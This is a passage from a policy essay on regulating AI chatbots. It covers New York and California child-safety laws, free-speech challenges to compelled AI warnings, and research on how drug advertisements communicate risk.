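- use flattery to keep the child engaged, or ask unprompted emotional questions
- bring up the child's private health or personal details from past chats
- promote suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug and alcohol use
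- urge the child to keep secrets or avoid trusted adults
- produce sexually explicit content

The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the state can order a company to destroy data it collected unlawfully and any models trained on that data. The attorney general's office will also run a complaint portal, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

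New York's earlier law requires a companion chatbot to remind users every three hours that it is not human. Between reminders, the chatbot could apparently tell a 13-year-old that it loved her. The new law forbids that claim, so it can protect a girl who ignores every notice or already knows she is talking to software. It should also be easier to enforce in one respect, because an investigator can pose as a child and record what the chatbot writes, without having to find out what real children understood.

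A notice also doesn't change what the chatbot writes. Adam Raine's family alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT raised the subject of suicide twelve times as often as he did. If that is true, a notice that ChatGPT was software would not have changed those messages.

California took a different approach in September with Adam's Law. The law limits the length of children's sessions. It also makes developers work out how their chatbots could harm children and explain what they have done to prevent it, and an outside auditor must check them, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Because companies must look for risks themselves, the law can cover dangerous features that legislators did not anticipate.

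California's audits could fail if auditors come to depend on AI developers for other work. Cain begins his dissertation with a similar failure at Enron, the energy company that overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars before going bankrupt in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, didn't correct or expose the errors. At the time, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often did both for the same client.

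### What conduct rules cost

A legislator who bans a feature has to know that it is harmful and describe it precisely. Some items on New York's list are easy, since there is no good reason for a chatbot to encourage a child to starve herself. Flattery is harder, because a chatbot that praises a teenager's short story might be manipulating him or encouraging him to write. A question about his feelings might be a trick to prolong the session or a first step toward helping him. Read literally, the rule about private details could stop a chatbot from mentioning a child's nut allergy when it suggests a recipe. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it's unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Companies have about two months between the signing and the start date to work out where that line is.

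The restrictions also burden adults, who could have ignored a notice. An adult who wants an unrestricted companion must first prove her age, because the restrictions apply to any user whose age the company hasn't confirmed. Companies have to offer at least one method that doesn't rely only on a government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. Even so, some adults will reasonably prefer not to tell a companion-chatbot company who they are.

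Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on how much people differ in what is good for them. Bubb argues that when experts know the right choice for almost everyone, a product rule will often work better than a disclosure, and its effects are easier to predict. When the US government tightened fuel-economy rules for cars, for example, it could estimate what the new standards would achieve, but the Environmental Protection Agency admitted that it might not know how new window labels would affect purchases until they were in use. Legislators seem fairly confident about what to prohibit when children use companion chatbots. Adults use companions for many reasons, and there is less agreement about which uses are bad for them.

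Neither state's law does much to help the parent with the photograph. Legislators can ban chatbots from encouraging secrecy, but they can't sensibly ban wrong answers, because every assistant gives some. They would instead have to set an acceptable error rate for each kind of question.

Liability is one way around this problem, because a court can judge one harmful answer without setting a standard for all of them. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, and Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after someone has been hurt.

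### Whether disclosure delays stronger rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most serious political objection to mandated disclosure is that it displaces better regulation. A legislature that has required a notice can say it has dealt with the problem, and companies can oppose further rules by arguing that users now know the risks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't propose a universal replacement. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they ask policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then what would help with each. Public Citizen uses similar reasoning in its petition to ban drug advertising.

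California's recent history gives the charge some support. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires reminders and monitoring for signs of suicidal thinking, but did not sign a second chatbot bill, AB 1064. CalMatters (2025) reported that child advocates thought AB 1064 would protect children better. If SB 243 had not been available, Newsom might have felt more pressure to sign the stricter bill.

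But any delay was short, and disclosure didn't prevent stronger rules for children in California or New York. Newsom signed Adam's Law eleven months later, and New York passed its bans within a year of its three-hour reminder taking effect. Gluck described the New York law to Levy as part of states' move beyond basic disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots work.

It's less clear that disclosure helped bring them about. The reports on crisis referrals that SB 243 requires could give legislators useful evidence, but the first aren't due until July 2027, too late to have influenced either law. Deaths and lawsuits probably mattered more. At the New York signing, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. For adults, New York still relies mainly on reminders and crisis protocols, and the reminders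 may yet take the place of stronger rules.

Legislators can regulate conduct and mandate disclosure together. Along with the chatbot bill, Hochul signed a law covering baby monitors that connect to the internet. A security firm had graded nine of these monitors, giving eight an F and one a D. Manufacturers must now build in features that keep strangers from watching or listening, and must also add a label telling families to use the security settings. The label covers only what the manufacturer can't do for them. A similar rule for medical questions would require the developer to test its assistant on rashes, fix what it could, and warn parents about the cases in which they still need to call a doctor.

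## The free-speech case against compelled AI warnings

Opponents of compelled speech argue that even a warning that does little good can be harmful, because a government that orders a company to warn people is choosing the company's words. They argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution permits this only within limits. Those limits helped to defeat an AI warning in New York in November 2026.

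### New York's vetoed accuracy warning

In 2024 Meta's AI assistant invented sexual-harassment allegations against several New York legislators. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, sponsored A 3411, the state measure that came closest to putting a general accuracy warning on generative AI. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* said it would probably be the first such law in the country.

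The final text of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required every "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display" a notice that the system's outputs may be inaccurate, or pay up to $1,000 for each user who didn't get one. According to LexBlog (2026), the original bill set the penalty at $25,000 and required companies to "consistently" warn users that outputs might be inaccurate or inappropriate. Legislators dropped those provisions and passed the bill almost unanimously on 9 March 2026.

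Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November, objecting to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored context, as Campbell reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The bill would have applied to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought this might violate free-speech protections. For example, a program that writes ghost stories would have had to warn readers that the stories might be inaccurate. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied her on the bill.

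Technology companies had made similar arguments through their trade groups. NetChoice, whose members include Meta and YouTube, called the requirements vague and the definition of AI too broad. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) added that a voice-only product can't "display" anything. Some of CCIA's other complaints were out of date because its August letter objected to the words "consistently" and "inappropriate", which legislators had already removed.

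Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different platforms, and he hopes to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027. His bill would have changed little for the best-known assistants. ChatGPT already shows such a notice, but Campbell says X's Grok has one only in its terms of service.

Hochul has supported other AI regulation. Four days after the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots. *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026) covers both decisions. In December 2025, she had also signed the RAISE Act, which requires safety disclosures from large AI developers, even though NetChoice had raised a compelled-speech objection to that bill too.

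### Three constitutional tests

American courts generally treat an order to speak as seriously as an order to keep quiet. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools couldn't force children to salute the flag. Product warnings raise a related worry, that a government could use them to make sellers argue its side. If one state can make chatbots warn that they damage mental health, another could make them warn that they favour liberal opinions, and either way the company would have to show users the state's opinion in its own product.

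But a seller has only a weak claim to withhold plain facts about its product from customers. Courts balance these interests using one of three tests, and whether a warning is upheld depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a company sells if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their meat came from.

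Courts usually apply the *Central Hudson* (1980) test to other rules on commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. The government must have a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. Under this test, a state therefore needs evidence that its warning works, whereas under *Zauderer* a reasonable connection between the warning and the state's interest may be enough.

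If the speech isn't commercial, judges normally apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive.

The Supreme Court narrowed the lenient *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that the test didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services and abortion was a controversial subject. California had also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court rejected that notice too, because California hadn't shown that it addressed a real problem and had required it in large type and in as many as 13 languages. The majority added that it wasn't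 questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or required disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

*NIFLA* left lower courts to decide what counts as controversial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes a federal appeals court's definition, which treats a statement as uncontroversial if there is no "good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute" about it and it isn't integral to a live political or moral debate. CCIA told Hochul that courts allow warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". That overstates the standard, which requires only that nobody can dispute the statement in good faith.

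### Cigarettes, prices and social media

Congress ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packs in 2009, and companies have been fighting them in court ever since. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied *Central Hudson* and threw out the FDA's first set of pictures, because the agency had no good evidence that they would reduce smoking. The FDA designed new warnings, and this time its stated purpose was to help people understand the risks. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit found these warnings factual and uncontroversial and upheld them under *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November. But a Texas judge postponed the warnings in January 2025, ruling that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers by requiring eleven of them when Congress had specified nine.

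A legislature that justifies an AI warning as a way to inform people has less to prove than one that says the warning will change their behavior, provided the court accepts the warning as factual.

New York's algorithmic-pricing notice is a closer comparison, because it concerns software. Retailers who use a customer's data to set her price must tell her: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) called the notice "misleading and ominous" and argued that retailers use such data to save customers money. Stempel reported for Reuters that Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, finding no plausible free-speech violation.

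The retailers appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns against business regulation, argues in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) that Rakoff used the wrong test and that New York never showed any public harm. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports the state. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Rakoff's decision seems right on the question of fact, because a retailer knows whether it used a customer's data. The customer may conclude that the price is unfair, but the notice doesn't make that claim.

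Warnings on social media have done worse. A Colorado law requires platforms to tell users under 18 how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health, citing peer-reviewed research or material from a state collection. A platform can comply by showing a pop-up when a user has spent an hour on it in a day or is using it late at night, then repeating the pop-up at least every 30 minutes. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation.

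Judge William Martínez blocked Colorado's law in November 2025, before it took effect. He applied strict scrutiny because he thought the state was making platforms give opinions on a matter of social and scientific concern, which went well beyond proposing a sale. Letting platforms choose their own wording didn't change his conclusion, since they would still have to convey the state's message.

Martínez noted that platforms have no economic motive to discourage their own users. That reasoning would also apply to cancer warnings on cigarettes, which manufacturers have no economic motive to print, yet the Fifth Circuit treated those warnings as commercial speech. His stronger reason was that the notices concerned social media in general and not any particular product.

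Colorado has appealed. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), 18 attorneys general from both parties support the state and describe its notices as "fact-based". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief opposing the state in July, when the case was still undecided. Minnesota's warning law has been on hold since that month, as Hoggard reports in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026). NetChoice sued California in October, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. It sued New York on 13 November over what Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls "state-scripted" messages. A week later, Hochul vetoed A 3411, which concerned a different warning.

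Disputed health warnings can also fail when a court regards the speech as commercial. Texas wanted pornography websites to display warnings about pornography's effects on health. The Fifth Circuit treated the sites as commercial but still blocked the warnings because the science was in dispute. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. A World Health Organization agency had called glyphosate a probable carcinogen, but most regulators disagreed. California lost even though it offered to describe the disagreement in the warning.

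### What courts have done with limits on drug advertising

Most of the leading drug cases concern limits on what companies may say, and the courts have often sided with the speaker. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients without FDA approval. The majority said the government could take the milder step of requiring a warning that the FDA hadn't tested the drug.

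In *Trump's New Drug Advertising Proposals Fall Short on Public Health* (2026), Beier and Osborn find the same preference for disclosure in other disputes. A federal court ruled in the late 1990s that the FDA could not unreasonably restrict truthful speech in the name of public health. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeals court protected truthful statements about uses the FDA hadn't approved. Beier and Osborn, who both held senior posts in the drug industry, would make sellers of compounded drugs disclose the lack of FDA review. But they think the new misbranding power the FDA has requested is too subjective to carry criminal penalties.

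This history makes fair balance easier to defend than the advertising ban Public Citizen wants. No court appears to have struck down fair balance. But a disclosure can be so long that it effectively bans the ad, and drug companies could argue this if the FDA ends adequate provision and requires the brief summary on air.

A mandated AI warning could also be challenged over its size. San Francisco required advertisements for sugary drinks to devote 20% of their space to a health warning. The Ninth Circuit blocked the rule in 2019 as unduly burdensome, because the city's evidence suggested that a smaller warning would be enough. A government that required AI advertisements to give risks the same prominence as benefits would need evidence that the warnings had to take up that much space.

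### Which AI disclosures could survive

No court appears to have ruled on a general accuracy warning for AI, so the risks in this table are predictions based on the cases above.

| Disclosure | Likely test | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured error rate, in an advertisement that claims accuracy | *Zauderer* | The company may dispute how the state wants errors measured | Low |
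| "May be inaccurate", on all generative AI | *Zauderer* for factual assistants; possibly a stricter test for creative tools | Covers too much and may do too little | Moderate |
| "May harm mental health" | *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny | Researchers disagree about the harm | High |
| A developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Unsettled | May compel an opinion | Moderate |
| A state-written warning of catastrophe | Probably strict scrutiny | Experts disagree sharply | High |

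An error rate is the disclosure safest from a free-speech challenge because it most resembles the fact missing from the advertisement in *Zauderer*. If a company advertises that its assistant can identify a child's rash, a state could require it to add how often the assistant got rashes wrong in testing. The number would concern the company's own product and correct a one-sided claim. The state would still need a test that experts accept, or the company could argue that the number is misleading.

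The warnings "may be inaccurate" and "may harm mental health" would fail for different reasons. A judge could accept that every generative AI system makes mistakes, as companies admit in their own notices, and still find A 3411 unjustified because its warning would have applied to both ghost stories and bank chatbots. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026) objects that the warning gave users "little practical guidance regarding when caution is warranted". Later evidence that people ignore generic warnings would weaken the state's case further. Legislators could fix much of this by limiting the duty to assistants that answer factual questions and requiring the notice where mistakes do the most harm.

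Narrowing the mental-health warning wouldn't save it, because the dispute is over whether it is true. Some people become dangerously attached to chatbots, while others say the conversations help them. A state would need better evidence about which users suffer which harms. It could instead soften the wording until nobody disagreed, much as California did with its notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. But parents learn very little from such a vague warning, which makes it harder to justify.

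Whether a mandated statement about catastrophic risk survives a free-speech challenge depends largely on who writes it. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered a New York law on hateful content online. The law would fail if it made websites adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct, but it could survive under *Zauderer* if it only required them to disclose their own policies. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld another New York law that makes social media companies publish details of how they moderate content, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

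The Ninth Circuit has been more suspicious. In 2024 it ruled against a similar California law on content moderation, and against another that made online businesses report the risks their services posed to children. It thought both laws required companies to give opinions on contentious subjects. California's SB 53 lets AI developers summarise their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which helps the state's defence, but it also makes them use the state's definition of a catastrophe. A challenge to SB 53 would go to the same appeals court. California could answer that developers can report the result of a safety test, such as whether a model helps someone make a weapon, as a fact.

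Regulating conduct doesn't entirely avoid these problems. New York barred landlords from setting rents on the advice of certain software, and in September 2026 a federal judge provisionally blocked that rule. The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test, though she called the decision a "close call" (Devlin, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026). A law that forbids chatbots to flatter children could face the same kind of challenge. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are anyone's protected speech; in 2025 a Florida judge declined to decide this early in a lawsuit against Character.AI.

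### Cost, conflicting rules and federal override

Opponents also have practical objections that would remain even if every warning were constitutional. A 3411 had no exemption for small companies. Adding one line of text costs almost nothing, but a startup that overlooked the rule and had 5,000 users in New York could in theory have owed $5 million. Because the bill covered licensees as well as owners, a shop that rented a chatbot from a larger company would have been responsible too. California's SB 53 avoids most of these problems by applying only to developers of very large models.

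The American Fintech Council adds that banks and health companies already follow detailed disclosure rules, and that a blanket warning might make customers doubt correct information about their own accounts. The council would exempt internal tools and ordinary customer service. The exemption seems reasonable for an employee's drafting tool, but less so for a bank's chatbot, which can also give customers wrong information.

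Conflict between state laws is a weaker objection to required notices than to design rules, because a company can usually satisfy several states by showing everyone the strictest notice. This becomes harder if legislatures prescribe exact wording. If ten states each required a different sentence, a company would have to work out where each user lives or show all ten sentences, which few people would read.

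Technology companies have therefore asked for a single national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers burdensome, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state rules.

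A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency with the necessary authority, or a court decision, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general override. The order also asked for draft legislation that would leave state child-safety laws in place, so reminders for children might survive a federal standard that overrode an accuracy warning for adults. Congress could replace state warnings with nothing or with a stronger national warning, which would be subject to the First Amendment just as New York's laws are.

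The First Amendment doesn't bind other countries. The European Union already requires chatbot notices, and a company challenging them would have to rely on European law. Canada's experience with tobacco shows that courts elsewhere can protect companies from compelled speech and still allow strong warnings. In 1995 Canada's Supreme Court struck down a requirement for health warnings that didn't name the government as their source. Parliament then passed a law that let companies attribute the warnings to the health ministry, and in 2007 the court unanimously upheld warnings that covered half the pack.

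## What people take from risk information in drug advertising

A government that defends a warning under the *Central Hudson* test needs evidence that the warning works. Drug advertising has produced a good deal of this evidence, because researchers can cut a few words from the list of side effects in a real commercial and compare how two groups respond. A warning can work by getting people to notice a risk, understand it, judge the drug to be more dangerous or choose a different treatment, and a change that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

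### How advertisements present benefits and harms

Drug advertisements rarely give numbers for benefits, and the numbers they do give tend to make the benefits look larger than they are, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a July 2026 white paper by Wang, Davis and colleagues. The advertisements list harms at length in small type, which hides how common and serious each one is. A television commercial for the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi showed older people enjoying themselves, with the line "You've still got a lot to be, with Leqembi". It described the drug's modest benefit without figures and mentioned the risk of brain bleeding only in the fine print.

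A claim can include a number and still mislead. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, cite an advertisement claiming that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, so about 13 in every 1,000 people avoided a stroke by taking it. Both descriptions are true, but many studies have found that patients and doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative reduction, such as "nearly half".

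Lists of side effects cause a similar problem. A print advertisement for Abilify, which some people take alongside an antidepressant, listed akathisia between dizziness and anxiety. Akathisia is a severe inability to keep still. In the trials, 25% of patients on Abilify developed it, compared with 4% of those on a placebo, but readers could not have learned that from its place in the list.

### What people notice

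Researchers at the FDA and the research institute RTI International tested how a video affects attention to the rest of a web page. In *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed each of 2,125 people with acid reflux or high blood pressure a website for an invented drug. Every site listed the benefits and risks in text. Most also had a video, either a patient's testimonial or an animation of how the drug worked, and some videos mentioned some of the risks. Participants then tried to pick out the drug's risks from a list that included false ones.

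People usually recognised a risk more often if the video mentioned it. Among those with high blood pressure, 87% recognised the risk of diarrhoea when it was in the video and 67% when it was only in the text. But the same videos made them less likely to recognise risks that appeared only in the text. Recognition fell from 69% to 59% for harm to a fetus, and from 63% to 49% for angioedema, a swelling that can block the airway. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that viewers may have assumed the video covered everything.

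The results for acid reflux were less consistent. Putting risks in the video raised recognition of bone fractures from 78% to 88% but made no difference for nausea. It reduced recognition of a text-only warning about breastfeeding, but only when the video was a testimonial. People also recalled far fewer risks than they recognised. When asked to list the risks unaided, acid-reflux patients who had heard them in a video named about two of the six.

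Participants in that experiment were told to watch the video, which started by itself and had no stop button. Shoppers choosing a non-prescription medicine pay less attention. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews research on the standard panel that US law requires on these medicines. In one study, 48% of people said they always read the instructions before taking a pain reliever. In another, 42% said they read the whole label the first time they took a medicine. Eye-tracking studies, which don't rely on self-reports, have found that people spend less time looking at warnings than at other parts of the package, such as the brand name.

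Mentioning fewer risks can help people notice the serious ones. *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2018), a study by FDA and RTI researchers, tested television advertisements that gave only the risks that were serious or that patients could do something about, and told viewers that the drug had others. The results suggested that viewers recalled those risks better (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*). Viewers also recognised the drug's benefits better (Citeline, *Less Is More*), so the shorter list seems to have helped the sales message as well as the warning.

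The FDA considered adopting this approach, but Public Citizen called the agency's study "fundamentally incomplete, flawed, and overly narrow in scope". The group asked the FDA to keep every risk already required in the major statement and to make the severe, serious or actionable ones more prominent. Another set of experiments, on how people judge severity, supports this compromise better than the FDA's study does.

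### What people understand

A drug facts box is a one-page table showing how often each main benefit and harm occurs with the drug and without it. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, both doctors, developed it from the trial data that the FDA reviews before approving a drug. Their box for Abilify shows that patients who added it to an antidepressant improved 3 points more on a 60-point depression scale than patients on a placebo. For every 100 patients, 11 more had a clinically important response than on a placebo, 21 more developed akathisia and 4 more gained a substantial amount of weight.

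Most consumers can follow such a table, though the FDA doubted they could. In a study of 203 people, 97% correctly read percentages from the benefits section. In another, 274 people used a nine-row box for tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, and on average answered four out of five questions correctly.

Schwartz, Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch then ran two randomised trials, published in 2009. The trials included 231 and 219 adults aged 35 to 70, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. In the first trial, everyone saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs under the invented names Maxtor and Amcid. The data were real, and Maxtor worked much better. One group of 109 people got a facts box for each drug, and the other 122 people got the usual brief summary. The second trial covered a statin and a blood thinner for preventing heart attacks.

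Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* reports that in the heartburn trial, 70% of the facts-box group recognised that Maxtor was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the control group. In the prevention trial, 72% of the facts-box group and 9% of the control group knew how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among the controls, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold.

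These gaps are very large partly because the control groups had so little information that they had to guess. The trials therefore show that people can use good numbers when they get them, and often guess far too high when they don't. Schwartz and Woloshin have declared a financial interest as founders and shareholders of the company Informulary. A separate randomised survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, also found benefits from formats that included their box.

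Adding explanations can reduce patients' understanding of a drug's side effects. Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, tested a one-page handout for Rheutopia, an invented arthritis drug, on 1,119 patients with rheumatoid arthritis or related conditions. One version told patients to call a doctor if they developed symptoms such as chills, swollen lymph nodes or night sweats. Another added the reason: "You may have a higher chance of getting lymph node cancer." Patients whose handout contained such explanations understood less about the side effects, though they did equally well on the drug's uses and warnings.

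The explanations did no harm when the text was in rounded boxes, so the loss must have come from the layout that resembled an over-the-counter label. Patients found the handouts equally clear with and without the explanations and felt equally confident that they understood them. Their confidence was only weakly related to their scores. A company that tested a risk notice by asking users whether it was clear could easily choose the version that taught them less.

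People can learn about side effects from a commercial, even though, unlike a handout, it doesn't give them as much time as they want. Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi (2023), in *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*, divided 180 Italian adults into three groups, who saw an American antidepressant commercial with Italian subtitles, an information sheet on depression, or both. Those who saw only the commercial knew more about side effects than those who read only the sheet, although the commercial listed them rapidly. The commercial-only group knew less about treatments and symptoms, which were the sheet's main subjects, so each group probably just learned what its material covered.

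### How dangerous the drug seems

Suppose a listener hears that a drug can cause stroke and liver failure, and rates their severity as 9 and 8 out of 10. She then hears that it can also cause headaches and dry mouth, which she rates as 2 and 1. If she judged the drug by adding up these ratings, the total would rise from 17 to 20 and the drug would seem slightly worse. If she averaged them, the result would fall from 8.5 to 5 and the drug would seem much milder, despite having two more side effects.

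Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, argue that people do something close to averaging. They ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans in all. Some participants learned about a drug's serious and minor side effects, and others only about the serious ones. Everyone then rated how severe the side effects were on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the experiments gave these results:

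| Drug and format | Participants | Average severity, serious and minor effects listed | Average severity, serious effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio of a real commercial | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta, real print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify, drug facts box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta, text of an advertisement | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol (invented), short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 |

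In every case the longer list made the side effects seem less severe, an effect Sivanathan and Kakkar call argument dilution. The differences were small, at 0.2 to 0.4 of a point, but the changes to the lists were also small. For Cymbalta, the researchers removed nausea, dry mouth and constipation, which took up three seconds of a 78-second commercial. The largest difference came from the facts box, so a format that greatly improves understanding doesn't prevent dilution.

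A simple average would have produced a much bigger drop, so people probably give minor effects less weight than serious ones. If the listener in the example gave headaches and a dry mouth a tenth of the weight of a stroke, her average would be about 7.9 instead of 5. One possible remedy is to help people give minor effects even less weight. In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group of 204 people saw the full list with the serious effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as when the minor effects were left out. In a separate test, changing the order of the serious and minor effects made no significant difference.

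Remembering more of the serious side effects didn't prevent dilution. People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial recalled 3.2 of them on average, compared with 2.8 for those who heard the shorter one, but still rated the drug's side effects as less severe. A regulator who tested only recall would have preferred the full version, even though it left listeners less worried.

People who saw the longer lists also rated the overall risk of using the drug lower, and in the Concerta experiment they rated it as safer to take, even though an extra side effect can't make a drug safer. Ratings of the side effects alone would be weaker evidence of a misjudgment, because someone asked to rate a drug's side effects might reasonably describe a typical one, and the typical side effect is milder when the list includes dry mouth.

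A survey on Alzheimer's drugs seems at first to contradict all this, because people who saw a longer list of side effects thought the drug was riskier. *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs* (Markell, Odouard and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,007 adults responded to one of four randomly assigned advertisements for an invented drug, Altana. The advertisements used trial data for lecanemab (sold as Leqembi). They described benefits and harms in words or in numbers, and either included or left out the severe side effects. Participants answered on five-point scales.

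| Advertisement | How effective | How risky | Likely to ask a doctor | Likely to use or recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, common side effects only | 3.05 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 2.93 |
| Words, common and severe side effects | 2.77 | 3.38 | 2.69 | 2.49 |
| Numbers, common side effects only | 2.45 | 3.24 | 2.35 | 2.19 |
| Numbers, common and severe side effects | 2.45 | 3.44 | 2.22 | 2.14 |

The two sets of results are consistent if people average the severity of the listed side effects. Markell and colleagues added severe effects to a mild list, which raises the average, whereas Sivanathan and Kakkar added mild effects to a severe list, which lowers it. Whether a longer statement makes a drug seem riskier would then depend on how severe the added risks are.

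The numbers had at least as much effect as the severe risks. People thought the drug was less effective and riskier when the advertisement described its benefits and common side effects in figures rather than words. When an advertisement already had figures, adding the severe risks made no significant difference in the main analysis, though a second analysis found an increase in perceived risk. Only 16% of the people invited completed the survey, so the averages are less reliable as national estimates. The results may also be specific to a drug whose benefits look small in figures.

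### Which drug people choose

The 2009 heartburn trial provides the clearest evidence on choice because one of the two drugs was better. Of the people who saw facts boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements.

A later trial with 2,944 participants tested short explanations of the evidence behind a drug. Regulators approve some drugs because they improve a laboratory result, such as cholesterol level, without proof that patients live longer or avoid heart attacks. Among participants who read an explanation of this, 71% chose a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who did not. A note on the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. These explanations addressed the choice people had to make, unlike the background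 information in the Rheutopia handout.

Risk statements alone have a weaker record. Sullivan and colleagues found that including risks in a website's video did not significantly affect people's intentions to see a doctor about the drug or look for more information. In the Alzheimer's survey, describing severe side effects in words made people less willing to ask a doctor, but the numbers lowered their willingness further. The survey also had no correct answer against which to judge these responses. Discouraging people from asking about a drug helps them only if the drug is wrong for them, and an advertisement can also discourage patients the drug would suit.

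Sivanathan and Kakkar go further than their evidence when they conclude that longer lists of side effects make drugs more attractive. They asked people how likely they were to buy the drug, how effective it seemed and what it should cost, and combined the answers into one score. In at least three of the experiments, that score didn't differ significantly between people who saw the longer list and people who saw the shorter one. The conclusion rests instead on two other findings, that the longer list lowered severity ratings and that people who gave lower severity ratings liked the drug more. These findings give reason to suspect that listing minor side effects helps to sell drugs, but the experiments didn't show it directly.

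Facts boxes therefore seem to improve choices mainly by showing how well each drug works next to an alternative. Fair balance requires neither figures nor a comparison, so a viewer who sees one commercial that clearly lists Maxtor's risks still doesn't know whether Amcid would be better for her. The choices in these trials were also hypothetical and made without a doctor.

### From understanding a label to using a drug

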